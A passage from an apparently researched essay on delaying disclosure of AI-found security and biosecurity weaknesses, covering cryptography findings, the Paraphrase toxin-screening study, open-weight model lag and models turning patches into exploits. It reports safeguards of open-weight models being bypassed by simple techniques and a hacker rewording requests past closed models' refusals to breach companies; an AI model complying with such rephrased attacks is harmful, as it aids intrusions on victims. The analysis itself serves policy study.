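| RSA is affected | Prince's advice | No public evidence |
| Attackers could use the weaknesses widely today | Rumour | Denied by the labs and US agencies |

An outside body has supported the first claim. The NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. Constantin (2026) reports this remark in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* but does not say whether the centre checked the mathematics itself.

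It is less clear how close anyone is to a usable attack. VandeHei writes that the labs haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. That fits Valsorda's guess that an attack is barely practical and that few organisations could afford it. Faisal (2026) summarises press reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and says that RSA-2048, a common key size, was not broken.

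The leaked target probably helps attackers only a little, since anyone hoping to break the internet's encryption would have started with the most common curves. The news that a weakness exists may help them more. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the known attacks on AES, the model gave up on the assumption that there was nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to keep prompting it. An official announcement that experts missed something despite years of study removes that reason to give up, for people as well as models.

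Partial warnings also harm defenders. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) that people who lacked solid information were panicking, and that panic is an expensive way to replace important systems. A rushed change can take a service down. The conflicting advice on RSA could have prompted such changes. An administrator who followed Prince's first posts would have avoided RSA, while one who followed the NSA might have moved to it as a stopgap. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice, which he described as a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

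Officially naming the affected algorithms would have prevented some of this confusion at modest risk, since the list already pointed to them. But outsiders don't know how much further a precise statement would have narrowed an attacker's search. If only one curve, or only certain uses of it, were weak, the names could reveal much more than Valsorda inferred.

### Backing a claim without publishing the method

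Google had a similar problem in March 2026 and dealt with it differently. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects bitcoin. They estimated that the attack would take fewer than half a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. With some of the work done in advance, the machine could recover a private key in about nine minutes, slightly less than the average time between new blocks of bitcoin transactions.

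The team published the estimate but withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions that the machine would run. It had published everything in the past, but now considered the risk of misuse too high, and it argued that coordinated disclosure allows long delays when a flaw is hard to fix. But an alarming estimate without evidence could by itself damage confidence in a currency. The team therefore published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets other people verify that a statement is true without revealing why.

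Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a small example. Suppose a public program adds two secret numbers, and someone wants to show that the answer was 5. Special software runs the program and produces a proof that it ran correctly and gave 5. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

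Google's secret was a circuit instead of a pair of numbers. It worked like this:

1. The researchers wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as its input.
2. The program tests the circuit on 9,024 random cases of the calculation that takes up most of the attack, and stops if any answer is wrong.
3. It counts the operations and qubits that the circuit uses and checks that they are within stated limits.
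4. The software then produces a proof that some circuit passed every test within those limits.

The program derives the test cases from the circuit itself, so the researchers couldn't tailor the circuit to a known set of easy cases. If a circuit gave wrong answers in 1% of cases, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, which is effectively zero. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would be about one in 8,000. This test is strict enough because the attack tolerates occasional errors.

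This is stronger evidence than a hash commitment because, if the checking program is correct, the hidden file must contain a working circuit.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found flaws in the program behind Google's zero-knowledge proof and used them to forge a proof of an impossibly good circuit, which passed Google's own check. Google repaired the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. But readers of a zero-knowledge proof can't inspect the hidden result for mistakes, so an error in the public program can mislead all of them. Publishing the program allowed outsiders to find the flaws within about two weeks.

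By stating exactly what they had proved, Babbush and colleagues also revealed two general features of their approach, though both were common in earlier work. Trail of Bits used the published literature to narrow down which problem Google must have solved. It also found a related paper, with code, that another group had released days after Google's announcement.

Anthropic and OpenAI might have used a similar proof in December, but they would have had to reveal which algorithm they could attack and how much computation the attack needed, the very details they were withholding. A proof might also be hard to construct for an attack that is too slow to run, like the one on AES, because there would be no finished attack for a program to test. In such a case, it is simpler to let trusted experts examine the work in private.

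Google's paper gives no date for releasing the circuits, so its approach is closer to permanent secrecy than to a delay. In realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, Justin Drake, one of the Google paper's co-authors, advises people to assume that researchers or governments will suppress the best algorithms from now on. He adds that a sudden blackout in academic publications would be "a tell-tale sign", which would mean that publishing nothing also reveals information.

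### Pausing the research as well

According to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, not just stay silent about the findings. It also asked them to leave further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources and reports that Google brought its research to a near standstill in November. One source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA has also shared proposed rules with the companies, under which it would get a first look at any significant findings, people doing sensitive work would need US security clearances, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be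 formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Reuters. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every lab paused, and the labs' joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause. The labs also cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research. But in a podcast interview broadcast the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when".

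The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. A spy can copy a file even if the method it describes is under embargo. A pause would limit what there is to steal, whereas continued research would make a stolen method more useful with every refinement. This argument is serious when the fix will take years, because the labs would have to guard the files for that whole time.

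Goldwasser accepts the need for care in disclosure, particularly when people need time to prepare, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. She argues that no one can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause at American labs doesn't stop adversaries from finding the same thing. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it. The cryptographer Matt Blaze made a similar point on 30 November, writing that cryptography improves because people make inconvenient discoveries and that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze, 2026).

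Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it.

The pause may also delay the remedy. The subjects Chen told OpenAI's staff to avoid included lattice problems, on which the new standards depend. Governments and companies are about to move much of the world's encryption to those standards, so this is a particularly bad time to stop looking for weaknesses in them. A weakness found in 2027 would be far easier to deal with than one found in 2032. The fear of theft justifies keeping attacks on today's encryption within a small, well-guarded team, as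 the NSA reportedly asked. It is a weaker reason to stop testing the replacements, because publishing a flaw in them early can still prevent people from relying on them.

Mallory Knodel defends waiting to communicate, rather than waiting to do research. She wishes that everyone had waited for the lattice results instead of speculating, and writes that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate". She seems right about the lattice results. Experts outside the company had the details, and their assessment came out with the papers only a few days after the first speculation, so anyone who waited until 30 November got a reliable answer.

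There is no such date for details of the other weaknesses. As Soghoian understands it, the outside cryptographers who know about them have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. A group like the one that reviewed the lattice results could do part of this by stating which algorithms are affected and how quickly people need to replace them, without revealing a method.

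## Does delay work for biological risks, where a full fix may never exist?

Companies that make DNA to order can update their screening software in days, so screening is much easier to repair than the encryption on billions of devices. The human body is harder to protect because vaccines and treatments are slow to develop, reach people unevenly and don't exist for many threats. This puts biology near the hard-to-fix end of Shevlane and Dafoe's scale. Someone who finds a biological danger can delay publishing until screening improves, but the danger may never go away.

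### The bird-flu papers

Biologists fought publicly over this long before AI was involved. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

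On 20 December 2011 the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The advice wasn't binding. Officials said they would set up a way for people with a legitimate need, such as flu researchers and health agencies, to see the full papers.

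Nobody built that system in time. Someone would have had to decide quickly which laboratories around the world qualified, and export-control law made it harder to send them the papers. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be better to publish the full papers after a delay than to publish redacted ones soon. On 30 March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence, the US board reversed itself, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, 134 and 185 days after the board's original advice. Both papers included their methods.

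No new vaccine or treatment arrived in those months. The delay did give the US government time to write rules for reviewing such research, and flu scientists paused similar experiments for a year. Supporters of publication argued that laboratories tracking wild bird flu needed the unredacted papers to know which genetic changes to watch for. Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak to either paper, but this is weak evidence of safety because such an outbreak would be rare anyway.

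The board's first plan failed largely because there was no working way to share the withheld details with everyone who needed them. A team of AI researchers later avoided this problem by keeping the details to themselves. Their software proposed 40,000 molecules, including known and possible new nerve agents, in under six hours. They published a warning without the structures and never made the molecules, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025).

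### The Paraphrase Project

A scientist who has designed a protein usually starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it. The company selling the DNA checks who the customer is and looks for similarities between the order and sequences known to be dangerous. But AI tools can now design proteins with unfamiliar sequences that should fold into the same shape as a known protein, and shape largely determines what a protein does.

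In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available tools to generate thousands of redesigned versions of the toxin ricin on a computer. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, checked the designs with their screening software, which missed them. Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast that a White House biosecurity official called this the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

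The team then widened the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins, mostly subject to export controls, and ten came from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports about 76,000 redesigned versions. Screening software caught nearly all the original proteins but did much worse on the redesigned ones. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions and that updates later raised average detection to 72%.

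The 72% average may make the repair look worse than it was, because many of the designs probably wouldn't work as toxins. The researchers scored each design on how realistic it looked and how closely its predicted shape matched the original. They mainly wanted the software to catch designs that scored well on both, and after the update it caught nearly all of these. Science News reports that about 3% of variants still got through, which is consistent with the 72% average only if the 3% refers to the designs most likely to work.

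Nobody knows whether even those would be harmful, because the team made none of them. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested the approach in a laboratory with harmless proteins. They found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape without working, and concluded that the tools of the time couldn't reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. The embargo therefore seems to have protected something less dangerous than it first appeared, although the team had no way to know that in 2023. The result will also date quickly, since design tools keep improving.

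| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft found the weakness | The two DNA companies, then a few trusted contacts |
| July 2024 | The team released tested patches | DNA companies, through their industry consortium |
| December 2024 | The team posted a first version of the paper | The public, without many of the details |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* published the paper | The public, with more data, and vetted applicants for the rest |

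The repair took less than half of the two-year wait. Wittmann recalled on the podcast that the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two, and that the team had expanded its paper within two months. He said they then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how.

Some of that delay was useful. A patch for ricin might have missed other toxins, so the team needed the wider test before it could recommend the update to an industry consortium of more than 40 companies and organisations. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the confidential work took ten months. The next 15 months, from July 2024 to October 2025, are harder to justify as time for defenders to prepare, because the consortium's members already had the patches and much of the remaining argument was about what other readers could safely see.

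James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and worked on the project, explained at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that reviewers' opinions depended on how much risk each would accept. The most cautious had the most influence, he said, because authors tend to remove information until everyone is satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreement by making the proteins and testing them as weapons. The December 2024 version left out a great deal that the team later restored, which suggests the team was too cautious at first.

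During the private phase, the team was willing to tell people who had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because keeping the finding from them achieved little. Jacob Beal, who worked on the patches, said there was no point in trying "to erect a door behind them" (Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*).

### A permanent restriction with an exit clause

When the team submitted the paper, the reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the details it had left out. The team proposed tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. This was roughly the system that officials had failed to set up for the bird-flu papers. IBBIS controls three sets of material, from least to most sensitive:

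- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the code that generated them

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the team had asked whether publishing each item would make harm easier than it already was. Much of the material would not, because the design tools were already public, so the team included it in the paper. The restricted items would save an attacker work. The sequences alone would save the least, a record of what the software missed would save more, and the finished code would save the most.

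Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said most people affiliated with a recognised institution who have a good reason should get access. Applicants without an affiliation can explain why they have none, and IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons so they can challenge them.

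Microsoft says the arrangement allows for declassification "when risks subside", and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. It gives no date for a review and no test for deciding that the risks have subsided. Horvitz called it a "perpetual gatekeeping strategy", and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund it indefinitely. The restriction is therefore permanent unless someone decides to lift it. The delay was the earlier period, before the public knew the weakness existed.

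Permanent restriction does less harm here than it does for jailbreaks covered by non-disclosure contracts, because independent researchers can get the data and check the results. But an exit clause with no test for when it applies may never be used. Diggans wants someone to repeat the study every six months with newer design tools, and those repeats could supply a test. Once every major screening system caught all the withheld sequences, IBBIS could publish the sequences and the screening record at little risk. The code would have to stay restricted for longer, because it can generate new designs. Public tools may eventually do everything the code does, and keeping it secret would then protect nothing.

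An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain sees the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that this kind of defence is weak. That is partly right, because a good defence should stay secure even when attackers know how it works, and screening by resemblance doesn't. Alexanian expects screening to get harder as AI tools design proteins that look less and less like natural ones, and she said she felt the clock was "ticking down". This weakness is a reason to build a better defence, but publishing the current gaps in the meantime would help attackers.

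Secrecy also matters less if an attacker can avoid screening. Some DNA companies don't screen orders, as Ticong notes, so their customers wouldn't need the withheld details. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen for the risk to fall meaningfully. GEN published an open letter asking US lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Such a law might well do more good than keeping 76,000 sequences private.

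According to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Twist has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and Diggans thinks the number of people really trying to cause harm may be close to zero. But Twist could refer only orders that looked suspicious, and the project had shown that some potentially dangerous designs don't look suspicious.

### Biological AI in 2026

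The screening industry has started to make coordinated disclosure routine. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes the work of the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences. Its members have already responded together to possible weaknesses, including the Paraphrase finding and one from a study led by Ben-Gurion University. They now have data-sharing agreements modelled on those in software security and are setting up a permanent working group. These arrangements should shorten the next embargo, since Wittmann's team had to invent its process as it went along. Coordination is also necessary because a weakness in one screening tool often exists in the others, much as one jailbreak can work on several companies' models.

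In 2026, there have been more proposals than decisions about the AI models themselves. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, want developers to match access to risk. They point out that managed access also gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, which they lack when anyone can download it. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, would restrict some of the data used to train models. They propose five levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and would limit only a narrow set of pathogen data. Governments would reassess the limits regularly, which is a firmer commitment than the IBBIS exit clause.

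Jaime Yassif describes growing support among health-security and life-science experts for safeguards on high-risk data about human pathogens. Such safeguards would do little about data that is already public, because nobody can take back the copies.

Developers usually release biological models with open weights. In May the research organisation Biohub released protein-design models this way (BioPharm International, 2026). A developer can leave dangerous data out of a model's training, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested how well this works for protein models. Filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but the protection didn't necessarily survive further training by someone who had downloaded the model. Leaving data out may therefore delay access to dangerous abilities, but the developer can't control for how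 long.

### Does restriction slow the defenders?

Leaving data out of training can also hinder some work on defences. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM3. Nick Sofroniew, who works there, told the National Academies workshop that this made the model worse at tasks such as predicting how well a virus will thrive. Many researchers use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines. The company called its approach cautious and said it would consider including such data in future models.

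At the same workshop, Diggans warned that vague or excessive caution can hold up work on countermeasures. Anthony Gitter, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted openness to remain the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Yassif favoured tiered access but said that it would be expensive and that university researchers and small start-ups couldn't afford it. Without government funding, small laboratories may have to choose between releasing a model openly and not releasing it at all.

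EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk, because the same tools could be very important for vaccines, farming and medicine. This principle is hard to apply when reviewers can't agree on the size of the risk.

A restriction would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal for five data levels, asks how it would have worked in early 2020. Scientists put the virus's genome online in the second week of January, and Moderna settled its vaccine design within days. A committee that took two weeks to approve each applicant would have delayed that work, and attackers could obtain the virus anyway once it was spreading among people. Any system that restricts access to pathogen data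 needs an emergency rule, agreed before an outbreak, that opens the relevant data at once.

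## How long does a delay stay useful when open-weight models catch up?

Withholding the details of a software flaw achieves little once other people can work them out, just as restricting access to a virus's genome does little once the virus is spreading among people. If an AI model found the flaw, other people can find it too once they get a good enough model, which takes several months if they have to wait for an open-weight one. They can also read the fix and work backwards to the flaw, which now takes a day or two and sometimes less.

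### How far behind are open-weight models?

The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It matters for embargoes because the developer of a closed model can refuse an attacker's requests or close the attacker's account, but nobody can do either once the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model. Open-weight models' safeguards can also be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper was published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

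In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to eight that usually need an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

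In the other kind of test, a model had to attack a simulated computer network by itself. The main example imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when new.

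AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them and because a model can stall on a network either when it can't manage the next step or when it can't keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

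The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), assessed GLM-5.2 the same month and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and has a separate index for cybersecurity. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the general index, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026 and about three months in October 2025.

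Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured how many days earlier the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score had come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, had a lag of 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. A month later no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

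| Measured by | Date | Type of test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
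| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

### Why the measurements differ

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the tasks tested. Epoch AI's figures put open-weight models further behind at hacking than in general, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. A developer can change either pattern by choosing what to train for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

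GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading closed models.

The date one counts from also matters, as Kimi's two figures show. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August 2026 gives roughly January or February, when Opus 4.6 came out. Counting back the same time from mid-October, when Lee and Barry published, gives mid-March to mid-April, when Claude Mythos Preview was announced. The two models have very different levels of hacking ability.

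Researchers also have to decide which closed models to include. Raschka counts only models the public could use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lab that uses an unreleased model to find a flaw therefore has a longer lead over open-weight users than these figures suggest.

All of these measurements start from an open-weight model and count back to a closed one. Someone with a secret finding needs to count forward from the closed model that produced it, and that lead can vary a lot, even between models that one company released less than three months apart. By Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, kept its lead for 64 days. Fable 5, released on 9 June, may have kept its lead for 148 days, until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared.

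Open-weight models took a little under five months to catch up with Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In mid-August Z.ai was still limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but the weights were public by about the end of the month. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models able to build complete exploits by themselves, as Mythos Preview could, "have now arrived". They don't mean that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview at everything.

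An average lag doesn't predict when someone will rediscover a particular flaw. Raschka gives the lag at release for five well-known open-weight models: 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. The average is 107 days, but none of the five is within ten days of it. Flaws also differ in difficulty, so an older model may be able to find one that a newer model happened to find first.

Open-weight models are also cheaper, so attackers can afford more attempts. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so $1,000 would pay for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with V4-Pro. Attackers can make up for a model's lower success rate by trying more times, provided they can recognise a success.

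A flaw might also stay secret for longer than the lag, because somebody still has to point the new model at the right code, and the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the best closed models, so an attacker with little money may have to wait longer than one who can rent servers.

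The lag before open-weight models catch up doesn't apply to people who use closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in encryption.

Criminals can also use closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and carried on.

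### Did small open models find the same flaws?

Soon after the April announcement, people reported that much cheaper models could find the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If they were right, those models hardly lagged behind Mythos Preview on these flaws, and keeping similar ones secret would have protected very little.

The answer depends mostly on how much the testers told the models. Cheap open models did well when testers chose the code and named the type of bug. But in Semgrep's test, where the models had a whole FreeBSD file to search, the best open-weight model succeeded in only one of eight attempts. Even the file was a large hint, because the testers already knew which of the operating system's thousands of files to use.

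A one-in-eight success rate still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent one-in-eight chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 93% (1 − (7/8)²⁰). But those attempts would also produce about 17 wrong answers, and the attacker would have to work out which answer was right, then do the same for all the other files. The one-in-eight figure also comes from only eight attempts, so the true rate could be below 1% or as high as about 50%.

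Later claims need the same check. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in June that GLM-5.2 performs in roughly the same range as Mythos on "targeted" tests of finding flaws. A good result on targeted tests doesn't show that the model could have found the same flaws by searching an operating system.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the AI security company Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. Aisle's claim is about the whole system it sells, which its specialists have built around AI models. An attacker who downloads a model doesn't get that system.

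Withholding details in April may still have been useful despite the early reproductions, which show that open-weight models' lag protects a flaw only from people who don't know where to look.

### When attackers can read the fix

A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was. Developing an exploit from that comparison used to require scarce skills and a lot of time, but a model can now do much of the work.

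Firefox is particularly exposed because its source code is public. Mozilla adds security fixes to the code before it ships the version that contains them. It describes the fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone can read the changes before ordinary users can install them.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a report for Epoch AI published on 29 October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an attacker with an open-weight model could do in that time. Cornelißen (2026) describes the set-up in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day the version came out. They told the model to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, and it had to pick out the security fixes and build an attack on its own. To succeed, it had to produce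 a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No safeguard stopped it, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

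The low price doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic environment for the model. A criminal group would also have to pay some of those costs, but only once.

The six successes weren't independent of one another either, because the attacks relied on the same unpublished flaw. They needed it because a published fix wasn't enough to get past Firefox's other protections in the most recent versions. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they published their work two days later. Attacks like these should now be harder, but the experiment shows that GLM-5.3 could supply the missing part of an incomplete exploit, which is more worrying than being able to read a patch.

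The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, but those failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since attacks with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a few days later, looked stronger than GLM-5.3 in early results.

Keeping source code secret helps less than it used to. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, yet Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use the compiled programs to build full attacks from eight of 21 patches. According to SecurityWeek, the model produced its first demonstration, which only crashed the computer, in 31 minutes. It finished all eight full attacks within 18 hours.

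Windows users can't install patches that fast. A patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers in a managed fleet, and many computers don't restart until they are forced to on day 11. Anthropic adds that turning an exploit into a real campaign takes further work.

The older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 crashed Windows with 13 of the 21 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview.

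Real attackers are sometimes just as quick. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after nine hours and 41 minutes. These two fast cases don't show how long attackers typically take, and the attackers may not have used AI.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* presents the security expert Himanshu Anand's case that the 90-day deadline is outdated. He argues that the deadline assumes whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who has spotted it. If that assumption no longer holds, there is reason to shorten deadlines. But the speed of exploitation mainly affects the days after a patch becomes readable, so it doesn't show that 90 days is too long for writing the patch.

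Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that may still be too slow. If a fix becomes public just after one weekly release, users wait seven days for the next, and an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has the other five to use it. This also counts against Bachmeyer's proposal to fix AI-found flaws in the open.

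### A timeline in days

Suppose that on day 0 a lab gets a new model, uses it to find a serious software flaw and reports the flaw. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability arrives between day 120 and day 210. Suppose also that attackers need two days to turn a readable fix into an exploit, which was the time limit in the Firefox test, and that 90% of computers have the patch after seven days, as in a managed Windows fleet.

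| Event | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 90 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can read the fix | Day 20 | Day 90 | Never |
| Attackers have an exploit | Day 22 | Day 92 | Day 90 or soon after |
| 90% of computers have the patch | Day 27 | Day 97 | Never |
| Details come out, with a 30-day wait after the patch | Day 50 | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| Details come out, with a 45-day wait after the patch | Day 65 | Day 135 | Day 90 |
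| Open-weight models catch up | Day 120 to 210 | Day 120 to 210 | Day 120 to 210 |

If the vendor patches the flaw, the open-weight lag hardly matters. The most dangerous period is the five days between the exploit and when most computers have the patch, long before open-weight models catch up. Even under the 135-day limit, the details come out only 15 days after the earliest catch-up date, and by then nearly everyone has the patch.

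Withholding details after the patch protects only the remaining 10% of computers, and only from attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch. This benefit is smaller than it was before GLM-5.3, though not every criminal will spend $1,000 on an exploit.

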